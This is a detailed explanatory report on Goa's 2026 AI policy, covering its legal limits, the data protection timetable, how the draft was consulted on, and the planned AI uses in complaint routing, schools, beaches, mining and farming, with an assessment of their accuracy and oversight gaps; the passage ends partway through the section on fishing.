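# Goa's AI Policy 2026 and the use of AI in the state's public services

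## What Goa announced, and the rules an Indian state works under

On 22 October 2026 the government of Goa, a small state on India's west coast, unveiled a policy on artificial intelligence. It aims to make Goa India's AI capital, with about ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees) to spend over three years, according to Business Standard's *Goa's AI leap* (2026). Four days later, Hindustan Times' *Goa launches AI Policy 2026* (2026) reported state IT minister Rohan Khaunte's plans to use AI across public services. The policy grew out of the Goa AI Mission 2027, a state programme from July 2025, and a draft that the government opened to public comment in May 2026.

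The full text of that draft is public, and it is the best guide to the policy's legal reach, though the October policy may differ from it on any clause.

### Goa and its government

The 2011 census counted about 1.46 million people in Goa, fewer than live in many Indian cities. Business Standard puts tourism and hospitality at 16% of the state's output and services as a whole at 47%. The Government of Goa's *Goa Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy 2026 (Draft)* (2026) puts tourist arrivals in 2025 at over 10.8 million, or roughly seven for every resident counted in 2011. Many of the people a Goan department films on a beach will therefore be visitors who cannot vote in the state.

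Konkani is Goa's official language, and the law also allows Marathi for official purposes. About two in three residents gave Konkani as their mother tongue in 2011. English and Hindi are widely used, and the draft provides for AI teaching in all four languages.

Voters elect a legislative assembly, and the chief minister and cabinet govern with its support. Pramod Sawant has been chief minister since 2019. Khaunte's ministry includes the Department of Information Technology, Electronics and Communications (the IT department), which wrote the draft and, under its terms, would run the policy. The state already deals with much of the public online through its web portal, GoaOnline, which offers more than 280 services from 41 departments and has over 9.1 lakh (910,000) registered users. The assembly's five-year term ends in March 2027, so an election is due within about five months of the policy's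 launch.

### What a state policy can and cannot do

The election matters because a later government can replace a state policy without repealing a law. In India, a state's executive issues policies through a department or the cabinet, and the assembly does not vote on them. The Government of Goa lists many such policies online, including ones on drones, start-ups, beach shacks and electric vehicles.

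The Constitution lets a state government act on the subjects on which its legislature may make laws. In *Ram Jawaya Kapur v. State of Punjab* (1955), the Supreme Court held that a government needs no specific statute to carry on an activity within those subjects, but does need one to encroach on private rights. A state therefore cannot use a policy alone to create a criminal offence, fine a business or remove a statutory right.

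The draft can still bind many people. It covers every department, board, state-owned company and local council under the government of Goa, and ministers can order these bodies to comply. It also covers anyone who takes a state grant, contract or concession for AI work in Goa, who is bound by its terms. If a supplier breaks the AI conditions in a tender, the state may end the contract, withhold payment or bar the firm from future tenders. Other private firms, colleges and individuals come under the draft when they choose to apply for a benefit or certificate.

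One part of the scope clause is harder to reconcile with this. It covers AI systems "deployed in Goa's critical sectors", including tourism and healthcare, and the draft extends to systems operated from outside the state if they have substantial effects inside it. Read literally, that includes a private hotel's booking chatbot on a server in Bengaluru. But if the hotel takes no grant, contract or certificate from the state, the government has nothing to withhold, and the policy alone gives it no power to fine. For businesses like that, the clause is closer to a statement of intent, and Goa would need a law to make it binding.

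The draft excludes AI systems that fall exclusively under central ministries or defence establishments. This leaves a gap in practice, since the navy runs the airfield at Dabolim and the central government runs the railways and the coastguard. The draft also excludes personal, non-commercial use, as well as basic research until someone deploys the result.

Such a policy takes effect when the government notifies it, meaning formally publishes it. Under the draft, the policy lasts three years from the date of notification, and the IT department has six months from that date to publish an action plan with detailed targets. Unveiling the policy at a public event does not start either period. The draft leaves funding to separate orders from the finance department, so notification does not release money, and each scheme needs its own financial approval.

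A government may have to keep the promises it publishes in a policy, even though notification does not turn the policy into a statute. In 2020 the Supreme Court held Jharkhand to a rebate on electricity duty that the state's industrial policy had promised and that officials had been slow to notify. A start-up relying on a subsidy in Goa's policy might be able to make a similar argument. A resident trying to enforce a safeguard, such as human review of an AI decision, would have a less certain case, because the precedent concerns a specific financial promise to investors.

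### What the centre controls

The division of powers between the states and the central government (the centre) also limits what Goa can do. The Constitution sorts the subjects of legislation into three lists. The Union List belongs to Parliament and includes telephones, broadcasting and other forms of communication. The State List belongs to the state legislatures and includes police, hospitals, local government and agriculture. Parliament and the states share the Concurrent List, which includes education. If a central law and a state law on a shared subject conflict, the central law normally prevails.

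Central law governs online platforms, chiefly through the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the rules under it. Goa cannot set its own rules on what a social network must take down or how fast. Its police can investigate an offence and send the platform a request, but central rules govern what happens next. Central law also governs data protection. The draft's plan to attract foreign AI workers with long-stay visas depends on the central government, because states do not issue visas.

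Goa does control its own police force, government schools and public hospitals, and the software its departments buy. A state doesn't need Parliament's permission to require a doctor's review whenever its hospitals use a diagnostic tool, or to bar its departments from buying a system whose maker refuses an audit. Most of the draft's enforceable content sensibly covers this area, so the quality of tenders and contracts will matter more than the policy's general principles.

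### The data protection act

The central law that bears most directly on Goa's plans is the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, which governs the handling of digital personal data. An organisation needs either the person's consent or one of the "legitimate uses" listed in the act, and it must keep the data secure and report breaches. The act gives people the right to see, correct and erase data about themselves. The central government's explainer, *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (Press Information Bureau, 2025), lists maximum penalties of ₹250 crore (equal to Goa's three-year AI outlay) for failing to keep reasonable security, ₹200 crore for failing to report a breach or for violating the duties towards children, and ₹50 crore for most other violations.

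*The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023) covers state governments, because its definition of a "person" who may be responsible for data includes the State. Delhi's government has already given its departments a timetable for compliance in *Phased Implementation under Rule 1(2) of the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules*.

But the act restricts governments less than companies. If a woman consents to the use of her data when she applies for a maternity benefit, the government may use the same data, without asking her again, to check whether she qualifies for other prescribed benefits. It may also process data without consent to perform any function under a law. The rights to see, correct and erase data apply only to data that a person has agreed to share, so they do not cover everything a department holds. Government bodies are exempt from the duty to erase even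 that data.

Police work has a wider exemption. An authority that processes data to prevent, detect or prosecute "any offence or contravention of any law" is exempt from most of the act's duties, though it must still keep the data secure and remains generally responsible for compliance. That wording is broad enough to cover traffic fines. The exemption includes the duty most relevant to AI, which requires an organisation to ensure that personal data is complete, accurate and consistent if it is likely to use the data for a decision about the person. A welfare department scoring applicants for a subsidy would normally have to meet that standard, but a traffic authority matching number plates to fines probably would not, at least under this act.

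The act also bars tracking and behavioural monitoring of children, subject to exceptions that the central government may prescribe. Any system that state schools use to predict which pupils will drop out would have to fall within one of those exceptions.

Most of this is still in the future. The centre is bringing the act into force in stages:

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions, the legal basis for the Data Protection Board of India, rule-making powers, and a change to the right-to-information law |
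| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, companies that help people give and withdraw consent through one platform |
| 13 May 2027 | Grounds for processing data, duties of organisations, individual rights, exemptions, and the Board's main inquiry and penalty powers |

IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) confirms the May date, citing an official statement. The Delhi Government's timetable gives 14 May, apparently because it counts from the day the centre notified the Rules, one day after the order that set the act's dates.

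In December 2026, no Goan department owes residents any of the act's main duties. The constitutional right to privacy, which the Supreme Court recognised in the 2017 *Puttaswamy* judgment, still limits what the state may do, but a person has to go to court to enforce it. The Data Protection Board is supposed to investigate breaches and impose penalties. The centre invited applications for a chairperson and four members in May 2026, but had not finalised the appointments as of 14 November, according to an unnamed ministry official cited in Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). Companies could by then apply to the Board for registration as consent managers, but it had nobody to decide on the applications.

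The change to the right-to-information law, which Indians use to obtain government records, is already in force. Officials may now withhold personal information under a broader exemption than before. The Press Information Bureau's explainer defends the change as a balance between openness and privacy, and notes that a public authority can still release such information when the public interest outweighs the harm. For now, Goans are subject to the broader exemption but do not yet have the new rights over their own data.

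The draft commits departments to "full compliance" with the act and provides for proper consent notices in AI services. If the October policy keeps those clauses, Goa could apply them as internal rules before the act's duties take effect in May 2027. From then on, people must be able to read consent notices in English or any language in the Constitution's Eighth Schedule, which includes Konkani.

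### The national AI guidelines and the IndiaAI Mission

India has no general AI statute for a state policy to follow. The central Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology has issued the India AI Governance Guidelines, a set of principles and recommendations. The draft dates them to February 2026, but the ministry unveiled them on 5 November 2025, according to its release, the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025). The error most likely comes from a government backgrounder of 15 February 2026, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), published just before an international AI summit in New Delhi.

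A committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, drafted the Guidelines. They consist of seven principles, recommendations in six areas, an action plan, and practical advice for companies and regulators. The principles include fairness, accountability and a preference for "innovation over restraint". According to the law firm JSA's summary, *India Artificial Intelligence Governance Guidelines*, they draw on an earlier report for India's central bank. The Guidelines recommend new national bodies, including an AI Governance Group and an AI Safety Institute, but create no penalties. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said at the launch that the focus "remains on using existing legislation wherever possible".

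Goa has a lot of room to set its own rules because no central AI law specifies how a state must test a system before using it on citizens. A state that wants such a test has to design one. Goa's draft policy does this for state departments by banning some uses and requiring prior approval for high-risk systems.

The central cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with about ₹10,372 crore over five years, some forty times Goa's three-year figure. The mission pays for computing power, datasets, training, start-up finance and work on safe AI. Goa's draft relies heavily on it. The state would get much of its computing capacity through national partnerships instead of buying its own machines, and would contribute departmental data to AI Kosh, the mission's dataset platform. It would also put forward 50 undergraduates and 50 postgraduates a year for the mission's FutureSkills training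 scheme, and it hopes for a national centre of excellence in Goa. Departments may seek mission funds on top of their state budgets. Goa does not control how this money is allocated, so several of the draft's targets depend on decisions in New Delhi.

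## From the AI mission to a published draft, July 2025 to May 2026

Goa modelled its own AI programme on the IndiaAI Mission. Chief minister Pramod Sawant launched the Goa AI Mission 2027 in Panaji, the state capital, on 14 July 2025, after start-up founders, local IT professionals and officials had brainstormed for three or four hours, according to The Navhind Times' *Soon, all depts to have AI-powered chatbots to address consumer queries* (2025). But in *Govt IT stakeholders discuss roadmap for Goa AI Mission 2027* (2025), carried by The Week, the news agency PTI reported that the government had only "started brainstorming" for a mission.

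Sawant expected results within six months, or by mid-January 2026. A chatbot was running on GoaOnline by early 2026, but the government had not yet published a policy.

### The mission and its council

The mission has four pillars: skilling, startups and companies, capital, and government and infrastructure. The IT department's launch statement, published by Live News Goa as *DITE&C UNVEILS ‘GOA AI MISSION 2027’*, lists the projects under them, including an AI policy, AI teaching in schools, a shared lab for startups, a Konkani language model, a hackathon and a fund to buy equity in AI companies. The department expected the mission to add "significantly" to the state's annual output by 2027, but gave no figure. Khaunte spoke of working toward 100% employment for college graduates. That was a lot to expect from a small industry. The Navhind Times counted about 350 small and medium-sized IT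 companies in Goa, about 25 of which worked purely on AI.

An advisory council of officials, companies and academics was supposed to steer this work, but it is unclear whether it was ever formed. On launch night Sawant said the government would form it soon. The IT department's director, Kabir Shirgaonkar, then told PTI in an interview carried by Editorji's *From beaches to bots* that the government had already formed it. But on 5 August Storyboard18's *Goa bets on AI future with mission 2027, council and chatbot rollout* (2025) still called the council "proposed" and reported that it would lead the drafting of the policy.

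In the end, the IT department drafted the policy itself. The Government of Goa's draft lists both the council and the mission's planned non-profit company among the institutions the state has yet to establish, although Khaunte had said in August 2025 that the company would give the mission "a legal standing". The draft says the state cabinet approved the mission but does not give a date.

### From the Delhi summit to a first draft

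In August 2025 the IT department held a workshop on AI in government and signed an agreement with BHASHINI, the central government's translation programme. In February 2026 officials announced the mission again at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The Goan's *Goa unveils AI Mission 2027 at national summit* (2026) reported more than 840 exhibitors, including five Goan start-ups.

Officials counted a little over 200 visitors to Goa's pavilion in six days, or about 35 a day. The visitors included delegates from eight countries, but this is thin support for The Goan's headline, *Goa’s AI push draws global interest at Delhi summit* (2026). A scientist from India's military research agency invited one exhibitor, Phosic India, to discuss adapting its hyperspectral imaging, which records many more bands of light than an ordinary camera.

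Work on the policy became public in early March. Goemkarponn, a Goan news site, reported on 6 March that Khaunte had chaired a stakeholder meeting in Panaji. The IT department already had a draft to share, according to The Mainstream's *Goa invites feedback on draft AI policy to boost innovation*. Goa Plus News named some of the participants: an education official, the principal of Goa Engineering College, three people from the business association ASSOCHAM, and a consultant from Grant Thornton. Others joined online, including two people from the Indian AI company Sarvam AI and a manager from the IndiaAI Mission.

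So a draft was circulating at least a week before Khaunte made his promise to the assembly, which is relevant to his later claim about how fast the government had worked.

### The hundred-day promise

On 13 March 2026 Aleixo Lourenco, an independent member of the assembly, moved a resolution for the government to write a "Comprehensive Goa State Artificial Intelligence and Deep-Tech Policy". In the text, published by the Goa Legislative Assembly (2026), he asks for a budget for semiconductors, an AI curriculum in schools, incentives for Goan start-ups and jobs for young Goans. He also asks for AI in healthcare, agriculture, tourism and public services, to make Goa India's leading AI hub. The text contains nothing on privacy, errors or a citizen's right to challenge a decision.

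Khaunte replied that the government would notify an AI and deep-tech policy within 100 days, as PTI reported in ThePrint's *Goa govt to roll out AI, deep-tech policy in 100 days* (2026). He also told the house that the department was developing an index to measure each department's readiness for AI. Lourenco then withdrew his resolution, according to The Navhind Times' *AI, Deep-Tech Policy in 100 days*. The assembly therefore never voted on the request, and the minister's statement is the only basis for the deadline.

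Counting from 13 March, the hundredth day was 21 June. Khaunte released the draft on 29 April, day 47, and described the promise in two ways that day. Goa Plus News' *Rohan Khaunte opens Goa’s Draft AI Policy for public feedback* (2026) reported the commitment as fulfilled, citing his statement that the government had promised a "framework" and had now delivered it. The Goan's *AI draft policy to be out on May 4* (2026) quoted him as saying that Goa would have its policy within the 100 days, after public consultation.

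The second version is closer to what he had told the assembly. He had promised to notify the policy, and a draft open for comment has not been notified. His boast that the department had prepared the draft "within 50 days" also leaves out the work done before 13 March.

The deadline passed without a final policy, and the government unveiled one on 22 October, day 223. That was 123 days late even if unveiling counts as notification. The government does not appear to have explained the delay publicly. The unveiling fell on the first day of the Goa AI Tech Conclave, whose dates the Marathi newspaper Tarun Bharat (2026) had announced. Officials may have held the policy back for a larger audience, but this is a guess and would not explain why nothing came out in June. By October the draft's timetable was out of date, because it called for a working process for AI Impact Assessments, the written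 risk studies for high-risk systems, by September 2026.

The policy also became narrower. The title no longer includes "deep tech", and none of the draft's six pillars mentions semiconductors, the first item on Lourenco's list. But the draft does have a pillar on responsible and safe AI, which neither his resolution nor the mission's four pillars had included.

### Who the government consulted

Most of the known consultation took place before the public saw the draft. The department had received 57 suggestions by 7 April, when its officials discussed a revised version with the Goa Technology Association. Goa Plus News' *Goa advances AI Mission under Rohan Khaunte as policy draft takes shape* (2026) named six sources for the suggestions and reported that the department had incorporated all 57. Three were business groups (the technology association, ASSOCHAM's Goa branch and the Goa chamber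 of commerce), and the others were the state-owned company Goa Electronics Limited, the state's education department and IndiaAI. None of the six mainly represents patients, welfare applicants or others whom a government AI system might wrongly turn down.

At the 7 April meeting, start-ups still complained of a lack of clear support and asked for better infrastructure, funding and a defined way to get their products into public services, according to The Goan's *Govt tweaks AI policy ahead of 100-day deadline* (2026). The published draft gives them a route from hackathon to funded pilot to full government use. It is less specific about funding, leaving most amounts in its budget to be filled in when the policy is notified.

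The public then had 15 days to comment, but the official documents left both the deadline and the email address for comments unclear. The Government of Goa's *Public Notice* (2026), dated 30 April, said the draft would be online from 4 May but counted the 15 days from the notice's publication. Read literally, that closed comments around 15 May, only 11 days after the draft went online. Goa Plus News' *Goa charts its AI ambitions, opens draft policy for public feedback* (2026) reported a window of 15 days from 4 May, which is probably what officials meant. The press release, the Government of Goa's *IT DEPARTMENT RELEASES DRAFT AI POLICY* (2026), gave an email address one letter shorter than the one in the notice, so some comments may not have arrived.

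The notice also described the draft poorly. It presented a policy about skills, start-ups, investment and "Policy, Governance and Digital Infrastructure", much like the mission's original pillars. A women's group or privacy campaigner reading it would not have learned that the draft bans some government uses of AI, or that it has a chapter on deepfakes.

The draft requires 45 to 60 days of public consultation before the state finalises its AI ethics framework, its Responsible AI Code and the schedule that classifies AI systems by risk. The policy itself, on which all three depend, was open for comment for 15 days, a third of that minimum. The department had already spent two months on meetings and revisions, but the meetings were mostly for people it had invited. Everyone else had only the 15 days to read and answer a document of about forty pages.

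### What came back

The department has not published the comments, a count or a response. No submission from an industry body, a civil-society group or an opposition party appears to be public either. Readers therefore cannot check whether the consultation changed anything between the draft and the October policy.

On 5 May, the day after the draft went online, the local newspaper The Goan published an editorial, *Goa's draft AI policy* (2026), praising the plans for Konkani and the focus on fisheries, healthcare and tourism. The editorial doubted that Goa could attract global AI companies on the draft's schedule and warned that AI services could shut out people with little digital access. It also found the privacy protections unconvincing and called for regular audits with clear lines of responsibility.

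The editorial's point about audits is only partly fair, because the draft already requires annual third-party audits of high-risk systems. Its question about whether the advisory council would be independent enough to question decisions is better founded. Under the draft, the chief minister or a nominated minister chairs the council, the IT minister is vice-chair and the IT department's secretary is member secretary. Industry associations and start-ups get five seats. Two more go to "representatives", at least one of them a woman and one from a marginalised community, but the draft does not specify whom or what they represent. Such a council could coordinate departments well, but it seems less likely to tell the IT minister that one of his own projects should stop.

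Other coverage was less critical. The Navhind Times' *Goa mulls social media ban for under-16s to curb addiction* reported that Goa was about to become the first Indian state with a dedicated AI policy. That claim is doubtful, because the draft has an annexure comparing the AI policies of Indian states.

### Social media for under-16s

At the 29 April press conference on the draft, Khaunte also said that Goa wanted to restrict social media for children under 16. PTI's report, published by PSU Watch as *Goa Govt unveils draft AI policy*, presented this as part of the AI policy, but The Goan treated it as a separate proposal from the IT department.

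Khaunte had already said in January that officials were studying Australia's law against social media accounts for under-16s and that Goa might "implement a similar ban", according to The Goan's *Govt studying Australia’s online safety law amid concerns*. In March the government set up a committee of officials, industry representatives and academics, according to The Goan's *Govt to study social media impact on children under 16, forms panel*. By April Khaunte was describing the plan as a restriction on harmful platforms and saying he was "not talking about a ban".

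He said the main reason was that parents struggle to control phone use. He did not want children to reach 18 and discover that they had "lost five years playing games", according to Outlook India's *Goa Proposes Social Media Ban For Under-16s, Submits Formal Plan To Centre*. The state had not yet submitted anything, despite that headline. Khaunte acknowledged that social media is a matter for the central government and planned to send a recommendation to Ashwini Vaishnaw, the central IT minister. He also said that enforcement would need an amendment to Goa's IT policy, according to The Navhind Times. A state policy cannot make Instagram close an account, so an amendment alone would achieve little.

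On 25 September, almost five months later, Khaunte was still planning to raise the matter with Vaishnaw, according to the Marathi-language Pudhari News (2026). In July, S. Krishnan of the central IT ministry had said that consultations on the question were under way and that the central government had made no final decision, according to Prokerala's *Centre in talks with stakeholders on social media curbs for kids* (2026).

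The centre's position then shifted several times in two months. In late September it told the Supreme Court that it would change the IT rules to stop under-18s from creating accounts, as Makwana (2026) reported in the Gujarati newspaper Gujarat Samachar. Sakshi Post's *India May Restrict Social Media Access for Under-18s* (2026) described a milder plan in which children might not be able to open accounts on their own. By 7 October the government was saying it had no current plan for a ban, according to the Tamil-language Tamil Murasu's *சிறார்களுக்கு சமூக ஊடகத் தடை இல்லை* (2026). On 25 November a Malayalam report by Sirajlive (2026) indicated that the centre would rely on self-regulation and set no age limit for teenagers.

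Goa's proposal has so far produced no restriction, and there is no public confirmation that the formal document ever reached Vaishnaw.

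## How the draft would use AI in public services

The draft lists about thirty uses of AI in public services, in its third pillar and in a chapter on seven sectors. Only the chatbots have their own deadline, 2027. Business Standard's short account of the October policy covers training and business support but mentions none of these uses, so it is unclear which ones the government kept.

The main uses, as the Government of Goa's draft describes them, are:

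| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public complaints | Complaints | A category and a destination | Not stated |
| Right-to-information requests | Requests for records | Faster replies, by means not stated | Not stated |
| Building plans | Plans | Faster scrutiny | Not stated, but a human must review a refusal |
| School dropout | Pupil data of an unstated kind | Pupils at risk of leaving | Not stated |
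| Disease outbreaks | Disease reports, social conditions | Outbreak forecasts | Not stated |
| Drug stocks | Not stated | Stock and supply plans | Goa Medical College, government pharmacies |
| Roads and bridges | Not stated | Forecasts of repairs needed | Not stated |
| Beaches | Camera video | Alerts about swimmers, currents, luggage and disorder | Lifeguards, coastguard, emergency services |
| Mining | Satellite images | A compliance dashboard | An official, who must confirm any breach |
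| Floods and coasts | Drone images for erosion, otherwise not stated | Live dashboards | Not stated |
| Farming | Soil, weather and price data, phone photos, satellite images | Crop, pest and irrigation advice | Farmers |
| Fishing | Sea and weather data, fish images | Fishing-zone advice, species and quality grades, price forecasts | Fishers and landing centres |
| Tourism | Not stated | Answers in six languages, recommendations | Visitors |

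The most important gaps are in the last column. For most of these uses, the draft does not name who would respond to a forecast or an alert, which helps only if that person has the time and authority to act on it.

### How a complaint reaches a department

Goa's Directorate of Public Grievances takes complaints by letter, email, WhatsApp and phone. Others reach it through the national complaints portal and the offices of the governor and chief minister, according to the Government of Goa (2024). The draft presents automatic routing of complaints as a plan, but the Government of Goa's *CM Helpline* website already advertises it for the state's 1905 phone line, app and web portal.

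Suppose a resident rings 1905 because a blocked drain keeps flooding the road outside her house. On the website's description, this is what happens:

1. A voice bot takes the call in English, Hindi or Konkani, and software turns her speech into text.
2. The software checks for missing details and for earlier reports of the same problem.
3. It assigns the complaint a category and sends it to a department.
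4. She receives a tracking number by text message.
5. An officer in the department reviews the case, acts on it and updates its status, and she gets a message when it is closed.

The third step is the most likely to go wrong. Such software usually learns from old complaints that staff have already labelled. It identifies which words tend to go with each department, scores a new complaint for every department and picks the highest score. But a complaint about a flooded road could be a matter for public works or water resources, and if the caller talks mostly about mosquitoes, it could look like a matter for health services. All three were among the first seven departments on the helpline, and another 45 have joined since, according to The Goan's *Govt to launch apps, 24x7 CM Helpline for grievances* (2026).

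If the software picks the wrong department, the caller still gets a tracking number and has no reason to suspect a mistake. The complaint waits until an officer opens it. The officer may forward it, which delays the repair, or close it because drains are another department's responsibility. Closing it improves the statistics even though the road is still flooded. If the software mishears a place name in the first step, an engineer from the right department may also go to the wrong village.

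The draft has no procedure for handling misfiled complaints. The helpline's staff site, the Government of Goa's *Grievance Management System*, has separate logins for call-centre agents, department officers and administrators. Any of them might notice the error, but someone needs to be responsible for looking for it. The draft plans a channel for complaints about AI, but to use it, the caller would have to know that software caused the delay.

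### How accurate the sorting is

The helpline's website claims a "95% accuracy rate" but does not explain what the figure measures or who checked it. It could refer to speech recognition, routing or something else.

A Russian government agency offers a better-documented comparison. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *AI Appeals Processor*, tested several models on 1,500 real appeals from citizens that the models had not seen in training. The task was to label each appeal as a complaint, an application or a proposal. Measured against expert-checked labels, individual staff were right 67% of the time, compared with 78% for the model the agency put into use and 82% for the best model. Beskorovainyi led the development of the commercial product, so he had an interest in a good result, but the paper sets out its method and its weaknesses.

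The same paper also reports a figure of more than 95%, from a later check in which staff saw the software's answers on live cases and judged whether they were correct. Beskorovainyi warns against comparing this figure with the test score, partly because the agency had retrained the model and partly because the staff were not judging blind. If Goa's 95% comes from a similar check, it is weak evidence of how many complaints are sent to the wrong department. Choosing among 52 departments is also likely to be harder than choosing among three labels.

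Nearly half of the Russian model's errors were mix-ups between complaints and applications, whose legal definitions overlap. Many appeals were both, such as a report of a broken lift with a request to repair it. A better model would not solve this, because both labels are correct. Goa's helpline has a similar problem. The Goan's *CM launches Public Grievances website, mobile app to boost citizen services* quoted chief minister Sawant as saying that about 10% of cases take longer, usually because they involve more than one department. Letting the software send a complaint to two departments, with one in charge, would probably help more than a few extra points of accuracy.

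In the Russian agency, a staff member confirms every routing decision, and average handling time still fell from 22.5 minutes to 10.25. Staff in Goa could easily do the same check. The Goan reported that the directorate received 3,984 complaints in the 2025–26 financial year, or roughly a dozen a day, and had closed 2,660 of them. Software that saved 12 minutes on each complaint would save about 800 hours a year, less than half of one full-time job. The stronger argument for AI here is that it lets people complain at night, by voice and in Konkani.

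Official claims about the helpline's speed also conflict. Sawant said it follows up within two days and that staff call back to confirm a solution in 90% of cases. The helpline's website gives 15 to 30 days for most complaints.

### What faster routing has achieved elsewhere

The draft's plan resembles CPGRAMS, the central government's complaints portal, which handled about 27 lakh (2.7 million) complaints in 2024. The case for automation is much stronger at that scale. IIT Kanpur, which developed an AI dashboard for the portal, put the number at about 20 lakh complaints a year and considered that too many to classify by hand.

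CPGRAMS replaced manual forwarding with automatic routing, and every central ministry had joined by 2022. In May 2026 the government added a voice chatbot that works out the right ministry and category from what a caller says. The Press Information Bureau's *Centralised Public Grievance Redress and Monitoring System (CPGRAMS)* (2026) reports that central ministries took an average of 157 days to dispose of a complaint in 2014 and 15 days in 2025.

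That is a large improvement, but it is hard to credit much of it to AI. Over roughly the same period, the number of officers handling complaints rose from 10,232 to more than 111,000, and in 2024 the government cut the deadline from 30 days to 21. Also, the average covers the days until an official closes the file, whether or not the problem is solved.

The government surveys people by phone after their complaints are closed, and reports 76% satisfaction for the first half of 2026. Results for state governments look worse. Tech Observer reported 36% dissatisfaction in April 2026, based on 30,621 survey responses about states and union territories. A government analysis of 5.01 lakh (501,000) recurring complaints, covered in Tech Observer's *CPGRAMS data*, found that closing a complaint quickly does not guarantee relief.

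State backlogs are growing too. According to the Press Information Bureau's *CPGRAMS Monthly Report- States/UTs* (2026), 233,714 complaints were pending with states and territories at the end of July 2026, about 36% more than in December. Telangana took 11 days on average to close a case, while Nagaland took 439 and closed 13 cases in seven months. Both states use the same portal, so most of the difference must arise after a complaint reaches the state. Goa was not among the 22 states and territories with more than 1,000 complaints pending.

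The next version of CPGRAMS is meant to include an AI check for complaints that officials closed by transferring them or without solving them. Goa's draft has no such check, although such a closure is the most likely failure when a complaint is misfiled.

Assam's situation is closer to Goa's because it is a state automating how it handles complaints about its own service portal. Its system classifies and routes complaints, resolves some routine payment problems without staff and opens tickets for developers. Sarma (2026), in *NIC Assam Launches Agentic AI-Driven Grievance Management Framework for Sewa Setu*, credits the system with "significantly reduced manual effort". The article is dated 22 April 2026, the day of the launch, and gives no figures, so this is best read as an expected benefit.

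### Records requests and building plans

Goa's online portal for right-to-information requests had received 2,634 applications by January 2026, according to Goemkarponn. Software could sort these requests, search for the records, write replies or black out personal details, but the draft policy does not specify which of these tasks it would do.

If software sends a Right to Information request to the wrong office, the error is fairly easy to repair, because the Right to Information Act gives that office five days to pass the request to the correct authority. Errors in blacking out text are harder to spot because the applicant cannot see what is missing. Software that applies the newly broadened exemption for personal information too often would make replies faster but less useful.

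Software that checks building plans typically compares a drawing's measurements, such as height and distance from the boundary, with the planning rules and lists possible breaches for an officer. The draft requires human review before any "adverse" decision, which protects an applicant whose plan the software would reject. This requirement may not protect the neighbours if the software misses a breach and the plan is approved.

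### Predicting dropouts, outbreaks and repairs

Dropout-prediction software normally uses records such as attendance and marks to list pupils who may leave school. Even a fairly good system produces many false alarms, because most pupils stay. Suppose that 20 pupils in a group of 1,000 will leave, and that the software flags 16 of them along with one in ten of the others. The school then has 114 names, 98 of which belong to pupils who will stay. That may be acceptable if a teacher follows up with a friendly conversation, but it is a bad basis for a note on a child's permanent record.

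The draft cites no system that has predicted dropouts successfully. Its model for schools is Andhra Pradesh, where pupils in about 8,000 government high schools answer daily questions with handheld clickers and teachers see the results on a dashboard. The answers can show a teacher what a class has not understood, but absent pupils give none, and long absences are among the clearest signs that a child may drop out. As outcomes, the draft reports that the system is running and has won recognition at an AI conclave. It gives no figures for learning or attendance.

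For public health, the draft cites Rajasthan, where community health workers and nurse-midwives enter data through apps and a platform tracks more than 70 indicators. It reports that the platform has reached over 46 million people and identified 6 million as high-risk. These are Rajasthan's own output figures, and they do not show how many of the 6 million were ill, how many received treatment or how many sick people the system missed.

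Rajasthan's platform identifies individuals who may need care, while Goa's planned outbreak model would look for unusual rises in disease across an area. Goa would build the model on data from India's disease surveillance programme, so late reporting by hospitals would delay its warnings.

Forecasting drug stocks looks like a better place to start. A hospital can compare each forecast with the amount its pharmacy dispensed, and can keep a reserve in case the software is wrong. The results would be easy to measure by tracking shortages and expired medicine.

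Road repairs are harder because the complaint data are uneven. A public works department app received 16,414 road complaints between May 2024 and February 2025, according to The Goan. An engineer visits each site and marks the defect, and the contractor uploads proof of the repair. The department counted every case as resolved. These records would be useful for learning where roads fail, but one constituency, Shiroda, produced no complaints. A model trained only on complaints might predict no road defects in Shiroda, when its residents may just not use the app. Regular inspections would have to provide the missing data.

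### Watching beaches, mines and coasts

The beach system is the most detailed of the draft's plans. Software would monitor camera feeds from busy beaches for swimmers in distress and rip currents, and automatically alert lifeguards and emergency services. The same cameras would also be used to detect unattended luggage and public disorder. A false alarm about disorder could bring police to a group of people who have done nothing wrong, which is more serious than taking up a few minutes of a lifeguard's time. The draft requires a Human Oversight Plan for the whole system, but separate rules for swimmer safety and public order would make sense.

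Other software would estimate crowds and warn tourism businesses, local councils and the public when a beach or heritage site nears its capacity. The warnings alone would not restrict access. The state would set each site's capacity with the tourism board, local councils and the National Institute of Oceanography.

The draft also proposes monitoring how residents feel about tourism. Software would analyse their reviews and feedback for signs of fatigue, and the government would publish a quarterly "Community Acceptance Scorecard". The stated aim is to intervene before opposition becomes "entrenched". This could give residents some influence if officials respond by limiting crowds. However, it would miss people who don't post reviews, and it is a poor substitute for consulting a village council.

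The draft would use satellites to monitor "approved mining activities" in the Western Ghats and a dashboard to track environmental compliance at every mining lease. A person would have to confirm a suspected breach before the state takes enforcement action. Read literally, the satellite plan leaves out illegal mining away from approved sites, where satellite images might be most useful.

The draft promises live dashboards for floods and coasts, plus drones to monitor erosion and coral reefs. It doesn't set the water level at which officials should warn people or name who would order the warning.

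### Advice for farmers, fishers, patients and tourists

Cashew, paddy and coconut farmers would get an app in Konkani that combines soil data, weather and market prices. They could also photograph a diseased plant to identify the problem, and receive irrigation advice based on satellite images. The draft requires offline channels to continue. It models the app on Kerala's KATHIR app, for which the draft reports working weather advisories and soil testing but reports no effect on harvests or incomes.

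Goa may not have the data for this yet. Dias (2026) reported in *Goa lacks mapped data on cultivated and fallow land* that in December 2026 the agriculture directorate still lacked comprehensive maps separating cultivated from uncultivated land. Software that classifies satellite images could help produce those maps, and that might be a more useful first project than an advice app.

For fishing, the draft proposes price forecasts, advice on sea weather and fishing zones, and software that identifies and grades fish from images. The central government's ocean information service already issues advice on likely fishing zones, and the draft does not explain what Goa's version would add.

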